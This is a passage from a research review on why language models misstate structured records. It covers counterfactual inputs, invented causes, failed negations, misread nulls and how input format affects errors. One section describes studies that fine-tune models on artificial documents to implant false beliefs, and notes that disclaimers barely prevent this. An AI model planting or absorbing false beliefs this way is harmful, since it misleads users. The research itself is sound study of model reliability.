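Kochelka and colleagues tested whether models resist input that contradicts their training. They used 912 inputs in three matched versions. The factual version is true. The counterfactual version replaces names, dates and other items with real ones of the same type, so the Battle of White Mountain, fought near Prague in 1620, is dated 2013. The fictional version contains invented names. If models resist input that contradicts their training, their output should be worse for the counterfactual version.

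Faithfulness was slightly lower for fictional and counterfactual inputs than for factual ones. On a five-point scale, factual inputs averaged 4.49, fictional ones 4.46 and counterfactual ones 4.44. Before rounding, the drop from factual inputs was 0.030 points for fictional inputs and 0.049 for counterfactual ones.

Even this small gap may come partly from the judge. On a sample of 648 texts, the scores from the main judge, Kimi K3, were higher than the human annotators' by 0.35 points for factual inputs and 0.16 for counterfactual ones. The difference between those two errors is about four times the size of the penalty. The other judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, put the penalty at 0.177, but its scores matched the human scores less closely. If Kochelka and colleagues had used only DeepSeek, they would have found what looked like clear evidence that models resist false input.

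Individual texts do show the conflict. Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620 for the battle although the input gave 2013. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because he had not been born yet. Its instructions were to use only the given information and to keep all dates exactly.

Kochelka and colleagues then tried a stronger instruction, which told the models that some inputs deliberately contradict common knowledge and that they should treat every triple as authoritative and not correct it, hedge or refuse. The average score across all models changed by −0.012, and nearly half of the texts stayed word for word the same. The score fell by 0.188 for Llama 4 Scout, the model that had restored the date of the battle, and rose by 0.121 for the small Gemma 4 E2B. According to Kochelka and colleagues, the largest changes reflect only formatting in Upper Sorbian, so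 these figures don't show that the instruction made models more or less likely to override the input. The instruction probably had little to fix, because the penalty was tiny and the original prompt was already strict.

The models also labelled the inputs as factual, counterfactual or fictional themselves. In the small models, texts from inputs the model labelled factual scored 3.88, and texts from inputs it labelled counterfactual scored 3.44. This apparently much stronger effect reflects differences between models at least as much as any tendency to avoid repeating false statements. The small models' labels were hardly better than chance. Two of the models labelled most inputs factual, and the third labelled most of them fictional. Two of the three even scored higher on inputs they labelled counterfactual than on those they labelled factual.

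Disbelief is therefore probably a minor cause of errors in records overall. It can still matter in a large dataset because a "corrected" value is hard to spot. For example, a reader is less likely to question a battle dated 1620 than one dated 2013. The results come from short inputs and models with little or no step-by-step reasoning. A model that reasons at length about an odd value might behave differently.

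### The pull of connected prose

The fields of a record stand side by side without any stated connection. The patient record has no dates, no causes and no degrees of severity. Good prose normally has all three, and a model can easily supply them:

> After developing mild high blood pressure, this 58-year-old woman was found to have a 2.5 cm tumour. Because her lymph nodes are free of cancer, she is receiving paclitaxel.

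Every value in this text is correct. But the record doesn't show that the high blood pressure came before the tumour or that it is mild, and it gives no reason for the treatment. Most trials assign patients to drug groups at random, so the "because" is probably false. A check that only compares values with fields would pass the text.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, counted invented causes separately. A 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote 450 notes from transcripts of 25 medical consultations, using 18 set-ups. Two doctors checked each of the 12,999 sentences, and a senior doctor settled disagreements. They found hallucinations in 191 sentences, of which 20 (10%) concerned causality, or about one for every 22 notes.

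The rate could be higher for records. The patient and the doctor often say in a consultation what led to what, so the model can copy connections that a record would leave out. Another set-up provides weak evidence for this. The model first extracted a list of separate facts from the transcript and then wrote the note. It made 25 errors serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment in 25 notes, compared with 4 when the model wrote the note directly, and 29 minor errors compared with 5. Such a list resembles a record, and a model that writes from one has to rebuild the connections. But the extraction step may have introduced errors, and the prompts also differed in other ways.

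In the study by Hegselmann and colleagues, Llama 2, trained on the doctors' original summaries, added a severity word when it changed a patient's pneumonia to "mild" pneumonia. Annotators labelled additions like this "unsupported word". This was the most common label in the model-written summaries, with 44 of 114 marked passages, and it accounted for eight of the nine errors that GPT-4 made when given no examples. The label also covers words unrelated to severity, so these figures are an upper limit on the number of added severity words.

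Cleaning the training texts hardly reduced such words. In Llama 2's summaries, unsupported medical conditions fell from 16 to 7, but unsupported words fell only from 11 to 10. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a model doesn't need bad examples to add words like "mild". *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) describes a related shift in newer models, from outright fabrication towards plausible additions that nobody can verify from the source.

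There is less evidence about invented timing. Hegselmann and colleagues' annotators marked 35 unsupported times in the doctors' 100 summaries but only two in the 100 by models. An invented date is easy to mark, but an invented order of events can be easy to miss because a single conjunction can introduce it, as "after" does above. None of these studies counted that error separately.

Such additions are probably rare when current models rewrite short inputs. The large models seldom invented anything in the study by Kochelka and colleagues, which would have counted an added cause or severity word as invented content. But the study's prompt forbade the models to infer or embellish. A model has many more opportunities to connect facts when it writes a longer text about a 40-field record under a looser instruction.

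### Which causes have researchers tested by changing them?

A correlation between a suspected cause and the errors can have other explanations. An experiment that changes only the suspected cause is more convincing. By this standard, the case for divergent training texts is the strongest, because Llama 2 made fewer additions after Hegselmann and colleagues removed the unsupported statements from its training texts. Kochelka and colleagues also ran such an experiment by swapping true facts for false ones, and showed that conflict with learned knowledge has very little effect on the average text.

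The evidence on weak grounding in current models is correlational. Li and colleagues call their analysis observational and suggest intervention studies. Such a study could, for example, increase a model's attention to the record while it writes and test whether it invents less. Tian and colleagues did change how a model used its source, but in a 2019 system that has little in common with today's models.

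Nobody has tested in isolation whether writing connected prose leads models to add things that are not in the record. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, one prompt told GPT-4 not to relate causes to medical conditions unless the doctor had done so. A later prompt left out that sentence but also differed in many other ways, so comparing the two can't show whether the instruction worked. A simple, direct test would be to have one model write the same records twice, once as separate sentences, one per field, and once as a connected paragraph. Annotators could then count the causes, severity words and time links in each version that the records do not contain.

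## Why do "no" and "not recorded" go wrong?

The patient record has "false" for diabetes and null for penicillin allergy. The record shows that she doesn't have diabetes, so a model that writes that she does has misstated a recorded answer. It doesn't show whether she has the allergy, so a model that writes "no allergy" is guessing what the empty field means. A model that handled the word "not" perfectly would get the diabetes right but could still get the allergy wrong.

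### Questions with a "not" in them

The most detailed recent evidence on lost negations comes from question answering rather than record rewriting. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of questions that differ only in a negation, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid is a good answer to the negated question.

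Yoon and colleagues built the pairs from six existing test sets, two on general knowledge, two on reasoning over several facts and two on images. They negated each question in up to four ways, using "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". After removing versions that were ungrammatical, ambiguous or changed the meaning in some other way, they had 105,048 pairs and used about half of them for testing. The table shows how often a model that had answered the original question correctly gave the same answer to the negated one.

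| Model | All test sets | PopQA (questions) | RippleEdits (unfinished sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% | 31.8% | 55.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% | 33.7% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.1% | 44.6% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% | 44.7% | 56.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% | 41.9% | 68.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0% | 43.8% | 68.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% | 59.2% | 85.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% | 56.7% | 86.5% |

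When the models changed their answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city. On average, the six open models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. One might expect the opposite, since a model that can name the capital of Spain should also be able to avoid naming it.

These rates may overstate the problem, because people rarely ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna, which filtered the questions, was instructed to judge their grammar and not to reject any for being unusual. A model that answers "Madrid" might have treated the "not" as a typing error, as a helpful person would. The test can't distinguish this from a failure to process the negation.

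### How a model processes "not"

Yoon and colleagues studied what happens inside the models by copying parts of a model's internal state from its run on one question into its run on the paired question and observing how the answer changed. They did most of this work on Gemma 3 12B.

The model forms its answer at the end of the prompt, and the effect of "not" gets there mostly through other words, such as "the capital of". At that point, it shifts the model's internal state in much the same direction whatever the question is about. Subtracting this shift restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of the cases where Gemma had handled the negation correctly. The effect was much weaker in Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.1, so this account may not fit every model equally well.

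The shift changes the later layers in three ways:

- Some attention heads take less information from "Spain", which weakens the pull of "Madrid".
- Other heads take more information from "the capital of", which keeps the answer within the category of cities.
- Some neurons in the feed-forward layers raise the score of particular cities, such as Paris. They tend to favour the same few candidates whatever the original answer was.

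None of these steps reliably checks the new answer against the one the question rules out. According to psychological research that Yoon and colleagues cite, people do something closer to this by bringing the original meaning to mind and using it to work out what to exclude.

A model that works this way can fail because it suppresses the original answer too weakly. For example, one attention head in Gemma normally gives more than a third of its attention to words like "Spain". When Gemma handled the negation correctly, that share dropped from 36.3% to 8.6%. When Gemma failed, the share started at 38.1% and was still 17.2% with the negation. Yoon and colleagues then artificially strengthened the changes that negation normally causes, using 606 questions on which Gemma had repeated its original answer. Gemma still repeated that answer on 57.6% of them, so weak correction explains many of the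 failures but probably not all.

A model can also fail because its most common answer to negated questions is the one it should avoid. For example, a model that tends to say "Paris" when asked which city is not a country's capital will get the question wrong for France. Yoon and colleagues compared questions where the original answer was also the model's most common answer under negation with questions where it wasn't. Models repeated the original answer more often in the first group in 42 of 44 combinations of model and test set.

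The link between confidence and failed negation is less certain, because its strength and shape varied between models. Yoon and colleagues suggest that confident answers are harder to suppress, which is plausible. But when they measured how strongly the heads that retrieve the original answer had supported it before the negation, they found no sign in any of four models that this support was stronger in the failures.

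Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *How Language Models Process Negation*. They found that the six open models they tested registered negation, but often not strongly enough to change the answer. They gave the models unfinished sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the scores of a right and a wrong next word. The models preferred the right word in 92 to 97% of the sentences without a negation, but in only 45 to 58% of the negated ones, where guessing would give 50%. Yet adding "not" moved the scores in the right direction in at least 95% of pairs.

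Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the problem to attention heads in the later layers that follow simple associations, such as the one between "fly" and "bird". Switching off attention from a suitable layer onwards raised accuracy on negated sentences to between 64 and 69%. They chose the best layer for each model using the same sentences, which inflates the result slightly, but all six models improved.

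They also disagree with Yoon and colleagues about how models succeed. In the two models they studied most closely, "not gas" mainly led to an internal representation of something like "solid", and suppression of "gas" played a smaller part. Some of the disagreement may arise because their test sentences often negate words that have a natural opposite, which "Madrid" lacks. Both studies found that when models fail, they have usually detected the negation, but something else outweighs it.

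### A training remedy

Yoon and colleagues propose a training method called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, or ALiT, which exaggerates the change that negation already causes. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities. Let $z(x)$ be the logits for the original question and $z(x_{\text{neg}})$ those for the negated one. The training target is

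$$\tilde z = z(x)+\beta\,[\,z(x_{\text{neg}})-z(x)\,],\qquad \beta\ge 1.$$

With $\beta=1$, the target is the model's existing response to the negated question. A larger $\beta$ pushes further in the same direction. ALiT uses the smallest $\beta$ (up to a cap of 20) at which some other token leads the original answer by as much as the original answer had led the runner-up, so the correction is larger when the model was more confident. The training also penalises changes to the model's answers to ordinary questions.

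Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on PopQA only. The table compares their results on the other five test sets with those of three standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on a suitable alternative answer, unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the original answer, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the alternative relative to the original. Variety is the share of answers in a category that differ from the most common answer.

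| Training | Answer changed | Changed answers of the right kind | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| Unlikelihood | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| DPO | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

ALiT is the only method that does reasonably well in every column, and it barely changed the model's scores on general tests. However, in a separate breakdown by whether the original answer was the model's top-ranked answer, the ALiT model changed its answer in only 40.2% and 67.1% of cases, which doesn't fit with its much higher overall rates. ALiT requires access to a model's weights, so people who use a commercial model through an interface can't apply it. Nobody knows yet whether it would make a model better at writing "does not have diabetes".

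### Earlier tests of negation

Researchers were reporting problems with negation before chatbots were common. In 2020, Kassner and Schütze argued that models such as BERT did not learn negation well enough from raw text, and researchers later built test sets for negation in reading comprehension, logic and images. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (Asher and Bhar, 2024) attributes answers that cannot be true to how models represent logical words, and proposes treating "not" as an operation on the model's internal state instead of as one more word. *Investigating and Addressing Hallucinations of LLMs in Tasks Involving Negation* (Varshney, Raj and colleagues, 2024) reports average hallucination rates between 37% and 72% for three open models with 13 billion parameters, tested on four tasks.

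The 72% is misleading as evidence about records, even though it comes from the task that looks most like record rewriting. The models had to write a true fact from keywords such as "Ronaldinho, FIFA World Player of the Year, not". One wrote that Ronaldinho had not received the award, although he had. Varshney and colleagues counted this as an error because they were testing factuality. But the model kept the "not" it was given, and the same sentence would be faithful to a record that listed the award as "false".

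### From questions to a field marked "false"

Rewriting `diabetes: false` as text is easier in one way than answering a negated question. A model asked what is not the capital of Spain has to reject its best answer, Madrid, and find another. A model rewriting the record doesn't need a replacement for diabetes, because it has to name the disease and deny it in the same sentence, so suppressing the word "diabetes" would be harmful.

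Models also seem to do well when they only have to understand a negated statement. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether models could judge if negated statements about geography were true. Two base models, not yet trained to follow instructions, did badly, and one of them, Apertus 1.5 8B, tended to give the opposite of the right answer. But a simple classifier could always extract the correct answer from both models' internal states, and both judged the statements correctly after fine-tuning on example answers. The base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 judged them correctly without fine-tuning.

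The rates that Yoon and colleagues found are therefore very unlikely to apply to records. The restaurant overviews that Niu and colleagues collected give a rough check. In GPT-4's 1,033 overviews, annotators marked only 145 passages unrelated to nulls, and at most some of these were failed negations. If GPT-4 had reversed even 37% of the false fields it wrote about, it must have written about fewer than 400 of them across all the overviews. That is possible if it usually left false fields out, but a much lower error rate is more likely.

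A model can encode a negation and still write the opposite because a familiar phrase is more likely, and this explanation probably does carry over. The failed negation in the restaurant data was "offers outdoor seating and takes reservations", where another amenity is a more natural continuation after "and" than a denial. If this explanation is right, failed negations should be most common where "true" is the expected value, such as diabetes in a patient with kidney disease and high blood pressure. However, Kochelka and colleagues found almost no loss of faithfulness when input facts contradicted what models had learned, so the effect is probably small in good models.

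The order of the words might also matter. In most current language models, the internal state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Zhou and colleagues found that models combine "not" with the word it negates within the first few layers, at the position of that word. A model can do this for "not diabetic", but in `diabetes: false` it processes "diabetes" before it reaches the value, so it has to connect the two later, either at "false" or when it writes the sentence.

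Nobody has shown that this makes records harder, but results from Yoon and colleagues weakly suggest that it does. RippleEdits consists of unfinished sentences such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", in which the negation comes last. All eight models repeated their original answer more often on RippleEdits than on PopQA, whose questions often have the negation near the start. The two sets also differ in many other ways, including their subjects and PopQA's use of questions.

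### How null becomes "no"

The direct evidence on nulls comes from the restaurant overviews, where Niu and colleagues tagged 1,642 passages in which a model had treated null as false. They classed them as evident baseless information rather than conflicts, because an empty field can't contradict anything. The number of these passages differs greatly between models.

| Model | Marked passages | Due to null | Share | All other passages |
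|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 354 | 209 | 59% | 145 |
| GPT-3.5 | 384 | 69 | 18% | 315 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,775 | 230 | 13% | 1,545 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2,803 | 439 | 16% | 2,364 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1,834 | 272 | 15% | 1,562 |
| Mistral 7B | 2,140 | 423 | 20% | 1,717 |

GPT-4 made three times as many null errors as GPT-3.5, but fewer than half as many errors of other kinds. It averaged one null error for every five overviews. A model can evidently get better at copying values without getting better at interpreting missing ones.

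The prompt for writing the overviews may have contributed, because it didn't define null. Niu and colleagues did tell the models that checked the overviews for errors that null represents an unknown value, not a negation. The models that wrote the overviews had to infer the meaning, and "no" is a reasonable reading in the many databases where people only fill in what applies.

### Following a stated reading

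Stating in the prompt how to interpret missing information could remove the guesswork, but only if models follow the instruction. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) used logic puzzles to test whether they do. Their benchmark, NAF-Bench, is named after negation as failure, the rule that a statement counts as false if nobody can prove it.

The puzzles consist of rules that depend on what is not true. In an invented example, a patient is on ward A if she is not on ward B, and on ward B if she is not on ward A. The rules allow two consistent answers, one for each ward, so the right reply to "Is she on ward A?" depends on which formal reading of "not" applies.

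| Reading | Rule | Is she on ward A? |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | Accept a statement if it holds in at least one consistent solution | Yes |
| Sceptical | Accept a statement only if it holds in every consistent solution | No |
| Well-founded | Leave a statement undefined if it depends on an unresolved loop | Cannot be determined |
| SLDNF (a step-by-step form of negation as failure) | Try to prove the statement and treat failure as "no" | The search never ends |

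Bao and colleagues generated 120 larger puzzles of this kind and used logic software to find the correct answer under each reading. Each model saw every puzzle five times, once with each reading named in the prompt and once with no reading named. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the prompt named the reading.

| Model | Credulous | Sceptical | Well-founded | SLDNF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
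| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 100 | 98 | 81 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 72 | 61 | 74 | 59 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62 | 67 | 36 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 72 | 64 | 31 | 43 |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made no mistakes. When the question didn't name a reading, they gave identical answers to all 120 puzzles. They answered "yes" or "no" only if at least one consistent solution existed and all such solutions agreed, and otherwise answered that it could not be determined. This cautious default matches none of the four readings exactly, so the question has to specify the reading even for these models. The three open models had no consistent default.

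o4-mini's errors most resemble a null turning into a "no". It correctly identified that a loop left a statement undefined, but then treated the statement as false in the next step. Llama 3 8B often missed the loop, and on puzzles whose correct answer was "undefined" it gave a definite "yes" or "no" 74% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 did so 71% of the time, but this figure overstates how often its reasoning failed. Its written reasoning reached "undefined" on 80% of all such puzzles, but it often then gave a different final answer or gave the right one in a form that the scoring missed.

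When Bao and colleagues shuffled the rules without changing their meaning, the open models changed their answer at least once in 54 to 67% of cases. The fields of a record have no natural order either, so a small model might interpret the same record differently after someone rearranges the columns.

The open models seem to have more trouble applying a reading than understanding the rules. On a separate set of 44 puzzles, Bao and colleagues had the models translate the rules into a formal program and used logic software to work out the answers. Qwen2.5-coder's accuracy rose from 59% to 95%, DeepSeek-R1's from 62% to 89%, and Llama 3's from 49% to 74%. Asking the models to write down the value of every statement before answering also helped, but less. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the small Gemma 3 4B from 41% to 91%, but the improvement disappeared when the same puzzles used more abstract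 wording.

These studies suggest that prompts should tell the model what a missing value means, although neither tested this by comparing overviews written with and without an explanation of null. Niu and colleagues show that models given no explanation often turned nulls into denials, and Bao and colleagues show that strong models can follow an explicit interpretation of missing information in a much harder task. Interpreting a null in a patient record also requires no chain of reasoning, so the instruction should be easier to follow there than in a puzzle.

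The instruction may not be enough for smaller models. The three open models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer models of the same size may do better.

Someone who knows the data also has to decide what a missing value means in each field, because a row doesn't show why the value is missing. An empty "date of death" may well mean that the patient is alive, while an empty allergy field means very little.

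### When a model learns from the denial

Rewritten records often become training text, and a model trained on them may absorb a false claim even when the text correctly denies it. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on artificial documents that presented false claims as facts. In some versions, they put a disclaimer at the top of every document, either a short notice that the content was false or a longer one that listed the false parts. The disclaimers weakened the models' belief in outrageous claims but had little or no effect on their belief in more plausible ones. When asked directly, the models could easily tell from the disclaimer that a document was false, but they didn't seem to use this ability during training.

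*Epistemic Goggles* (2026) reports a similar result. It compares a model trained on documents containing an invented claim with one trained on documents that also negate the claim. Both models started out neutral and came to treat the claim as true during training, and the negation did little to slow this.

The effect is probably weaker for rewritten records, though neither paper tested them. In a record, the denial is part of the sentence, as in "she does not have diabetes", whereas the disclaimers in *Believe It or Not* appear at the top of documents that then assert the claim. Other patients in the same table do have diabetes, so the model also sees both values and can learn what distinguishes them.

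The risk is greatest when a model learns about one subject from many texts that all deny the same thing. For example, a company might rewrite its product listings and train a customer service model on hundreds of sentences saying that a certain phone has no NFC chip. That model could still tell customers that the phone has one. An audit of the training text would find nothing to correct, because every sentence agrees with the record.

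## How should the record be written out and the prompt worded?

Someone who sets up a rewriting system usually can't change the model, but can choose the form of the record, the schema definition and the instruction that the model reads. These choices can prevent a failed negation or a misread null, but they can also cause errors that the model would not otherwise make.

### Four ways to write out one record

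The forms differ most in how they treat the two difficult fields in the patient record, diabetes (false) and penicillin allergy (null). The simplest form is a list of name-value pairs:

```
age: 58; sex: female; hypertension: true; diabetes: false;
penicillin_allergy: null; tumour_size: 2.5; positive_nodes: 0;
treatment_arm: paclitaxel
```

This list keeps every value, and a few lines of code can produce it from any table. But the model has to interpret each value. It needs the schema definition to interpret the tumour size as 2.5 centimetres, and it may have to guess what `null` means.

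JSON can hold the same values and also group related fields:

```
{
  "patient": {"age": 58, "sex": "female"},
  "history": {"hypertension": true, "diabetes": false,
              "penicillin_allergy": null},
  "tumour": {"size_cm": 2.5, "positive_nodes": 0},
  "treatment_arm": "paclitaxel"
}
```

JSON's groups give each field some context, and its quotation marks separate text from numbers and from the special values `true`, `false` and `null`. JSON takes more tokens than a plain list, and the model still has to interpret `null`.

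A third form leaves out every yes/no field that isn't true and prints only the names of the true ones:

```
hypertension; age: 58; sex: female; tumour_size: 2.5;
positive_nodes: 0; treatment_arm: paclitaxel
```

This is the shortest form, but it omits diabetes and penicillin allergy, so a faithful text can't mention either. It keeps the zero for lymph nodes only because that field holds a number.

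Finally, a program can fill in a fixed sentence for each field:

> The patient is 58 years old. The patient is female. The patient has high blood pressure. The patient does not have diabetes. The record does not show whether the patient is allergic to penicillin. The tumour measures 2.5 cm. The number of lymph nodes containing cancer is 0. The patient is in the paclitaxel arm of the trial.

Here the program has already turned `false` into "does not have" and `null` into "does not show whether", so the model only has to preserve those words. Each negation is also next to the word it negates, as in ordinary prose. But someone has to write up to three sentences for every yes/no field, one each for true, false and null. A mistake in a template affects every record that uses it. If the template for a missing allergy value is "has no allergy", the program will write that about every patient whose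 allergies nobody recorded. A person can, however, find the mistake by reading all the templates once, which isn't possible with thousands of model-written paragraphs.

Template sentences therefore seem the safest input for a record in which "no" and "not recorded" matter. If the record has too many fields to write this way, name-value pairs or JSON with an explanation of `null` are a reasonable second choice. This ranking is based on what each form preserves, not on an experiment comparing all four.

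### Leaving out the false fields

Wang and colleagues chose the third form for MediTab partly because some of their tables have many yes/no columns that are mostly false, and a full row might exceed the model's input limit. They also expected that leaving out the `false` values would reduce hallucinations from failed negation.

The first reason mattered more in 2023 than it does now. Their largest table has 48 columns, and models released in 2024 could already accept tens of thousands of tokens. Leaving out the false fields also shortened the prompt less than it might seem to, because the prompt still contained the schema definition with an entry for every column.

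The second reason is sensible, but the rule makes false and unknown look the same. A doctor reading the text about the patient above can't tell whether someone ruled out diabetes or never tested for it. The rule may work better for a predictor if nearly every field in the original table has a value, because a field left out of the text then almost always means "no", and the predictor can learn from its absence. If the table has many missing values, the predictor treats patients without a disease and patients nobody examined as the same group.

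Nobody knows whether the rule reduced failed negations in MediTab. Wang and colleagues compared plain name-value text with paraphrased and audited versions, but they judged these by how well a predictor performed, and none of their comparisons tested the rule on its own.

### Dropped fields that come back

The paper prints seven linearised rows together with the texts that GPT-3.5 wrote from them. The table compares each row with the full list of columns for that trial. It shows how many yes/no fields were dropped from the row, and how many of those the text states as true. A faithful text would not mention the dropped fields.

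| Trial | Yes/no fields missing from the row | Missing fields that the text states as true |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Breast cancer 2 | 23 | 3 |
| Breast cancer 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Colorectal cancer | 7 | 2 |
| Lung cancer 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Lung cancer 2 | 11 | 3 |
| Lung cancer 3 | 5 | 0 |

Five of the seven texts state at least one missing field as a fact. In total, they do this for 15 of the 64 missing fields, or nearly a quarter.

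Some of these statements could affect treatment. The first text begins by stating that the patient's cancer is positive for HER2, a protein that some breast cancer drugs target. The second adds vomiting, a lumpectomy (surgery to remove only the tumour and some surrounding tissue) and a bad reaction to penicillins. The third includes the five cancer drugs already mentioned and febrile neutropenia, a fever with a dangerously low white blood cell count. The text for the second lung cancer trial adds a history of antiandrogen therapy, chronic heart failure and poor circulation in the veins.

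The last text in the table is a borderline case. It mentions decreased neutrophil and platelet counts, which have their own columns and are missing from the row. But the row does list neutropenia and thrombocytopenia, the medical names for the same findings.

The prompt is a plausible explanation. It consists of the schema definition, the linearised row and the request "Please describe the sample using natural language." It doesn't include an explanation of what a missing field means or an instruction to use only the row. Because the schema definition lists every field, the model still read the names of the dropped fields, but without the value "false". It could easily mistake "anti-tumor therapy: xeloda" in the schema definition for a treatment the patient had received.

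Two details fit this explanation. The third breast cancer text lists the five drugs in the same order as their columns. And antiandrogen therapy is mainly a treatment for prostate cancer, so a model inventing a typical history for a lung cancer patient would be unlikely to include it.

Still, leakage from the schema definition is an inference. Wang and colleagues changed patient details before publication, apparently not always consistently. The colorectal patient is 45 in the printed row but 62 in a set of paraphrases that otherwise match it, including a body mass index of 24.883. If the original breast cancer row listed the five drugs and someone removed them during this editing, the published pair would look the same.

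A schema definition in the prompt doesn't always leak into the text. Wang and colleagues print ten paraphrases, five for the first breast cancer patient and five for the colorectal cancer patient, and none states a missing field as true. The prompt for these contained the same schema definition but asked the model to "paraphrase" the sample instead of describing it. That wording may encourage a model to stay closer to the row, although two patients are far too few to show this.

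A simple precaution is to have the program that drops the false fields from the row also drop them from the schema definition, so that their names never appear in the prompt.

An even simpler remedy is to rename a confusing column, which takes a minute and improves every text written from it. This might have prevented the mix-up between the colorectal trial's treatment arms and the patient's own arms. Four of the five paraphrases also kept the word "arms", producing phrases such as "taking arms Oxaliplatin". One of the lung cancer tables labels the equivalent field "treatment arm", and the text written from it states which drugs the man received.

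### Repairing the input

In *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems*, Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2024) measured how much such repairs to the input help. They used tables about politics from ToTTo, a dataset built from Wikipedia tables. Each model received a few highlighted cells with their column headers and wrote a short description of them.

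Many of the inputs were hard even for a person to interpret. Some cells combined a candidate's name, party and share of the vote. Other inputs lacked a cell that the description needed. For a 1996 election, the input named two candidates but gave a percentage only for the loser, Sprague Simonds, at 7.54%. Llama 2 13B gave that figure to the winner and made up 22.38% for Simonds. When the researchers added the missing cells, the model got both figures right.

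A "no" can get lost before the model starts writing, as in one example about a Minnesota referendum in which 53.84% of voters rejected an amendment. The input contained the percentages but not the cells that marked them as "no" and "yes", and every model wrote that voters had supported the amendment. With those cells included, every model reported the result correctly. The example is only partly comparable to MediTab's rule, because a percentage makes no sense without a label, so the model had to supply one, whereas a missing diabetes field leaves no such gap. But it shows that a model might not stay neutral about a "no" that the input leaves out.

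Column names mattered too. One column had only "±" as its header, and every model misinterpreted it. A header explaining that the numbers were seats gained or lost since the previous election fixed the error in both Llama 2 models, but not in the two older T5 models.

Sundararajan and colleagues repaired 210 inputs by hand and reran the T5 models on them. They gave the Llama 2 models only 40 of the hardest inputs. The table shows how many factual errors the texts contained before and after the repairs.

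| Model | Inputs | Errors before | Errors after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 210 | 134 | 51 | 62% |
| T5-large | 210 | 95 | 41 | 57% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40 | 50 | 24 | 52% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 45 | 11 | 76% |

Repairing the inputs raised the number of texts without errors or omissions from 2 to 17 out of 40 for the smaller Llama 2 model and from 5 to 23 for the larger one. The repairs mostly prevented wrong words, names and numbers. They hardly affected invented content, as the number of additions stayed at five for the smaller model and fell from seven to five for the larger one. The number of texts whose only fault was an omission rose from two to four for the smaller model and from four to eight for the larger one. In some cases, a model now left out a fact it had previously stated wrongly.

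These percentages probably overstate what a typical user would gain. Sundararajan and colleagues chose inputs on which a T5 model had made an error, and almost any change to such an input might remove some errors by chance. They didn't test changes that shouldn't help as a comparison. Many of the repairs also added facts, so the results reflect more than a change of format. The study is most relevant to records that people typed by hand or copied from web pages, because a table of patients exported from a database rarely has several values in one cell.

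### Rows, JSON and raw text

A later experiment by the same team, *Input Matters* (Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter, 2025), kept the source constant and changed the form of the data. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B summarized 30 basketball games from play-by-play logs, each with more than 450 plays.

Each model received every game in three forms. The raw log describes each play in a phrase such as "L. James makes 3-pt jump shot from 25 ft". For the second form, the researchers split these phrases into a table with separate columns for details such as player, action, distance and score. The third form has the same kind of details in nested JSON, with the field names repeated for every play. One of the researchers marked the errors in all 180 summaries. The table shows the average number of errors per 100 words.

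| Form of the input | Approximate length in tokens | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log | 13,000 | 7.05 | 6.04 |
| Table with one row per play | 28,000 | 3.20 | 2.92 |
| JSON | 70,000–80,000 | 2.17 | 2.14 |

Writing the record as JSON led to 65 to 69% fewer errors than using the raw log, although the JSON was at least five times as long. A longer input is evidently no worse if the extra length makes each value easier to interpret.

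Structure accounts for only part of the large gap between the raw log and the other forms. The log abbreviates first names, which Sundararajan and colleagues suggest contributed to the errors with names. With the raw log, for example, Qwen named players who belonged to neither team. The researchers also adapted the prompt to each form.

Comparing the table with JSON is fairer, because both contain full names and separate values. JSON still led to about 30% fewer errors. A likely reason is that each value in the JSON is next to its name, whereas a model reading the 300th row of a table has to connect each value to a header thousands of tokens earlier.

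If that explanation is right, JSON should have little advantage over name-value pairs for a single patient, since both keep the name next to the value. A patient row is also more like one play than a whole game. The result matters more when one prompt contains many rows, such as a year of laboratory tests.

Even with JSON, two errors per 100 words means about ten errors in a summary of 450 to 500 words. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably make fewer errors with every format.

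### Instructions and examples

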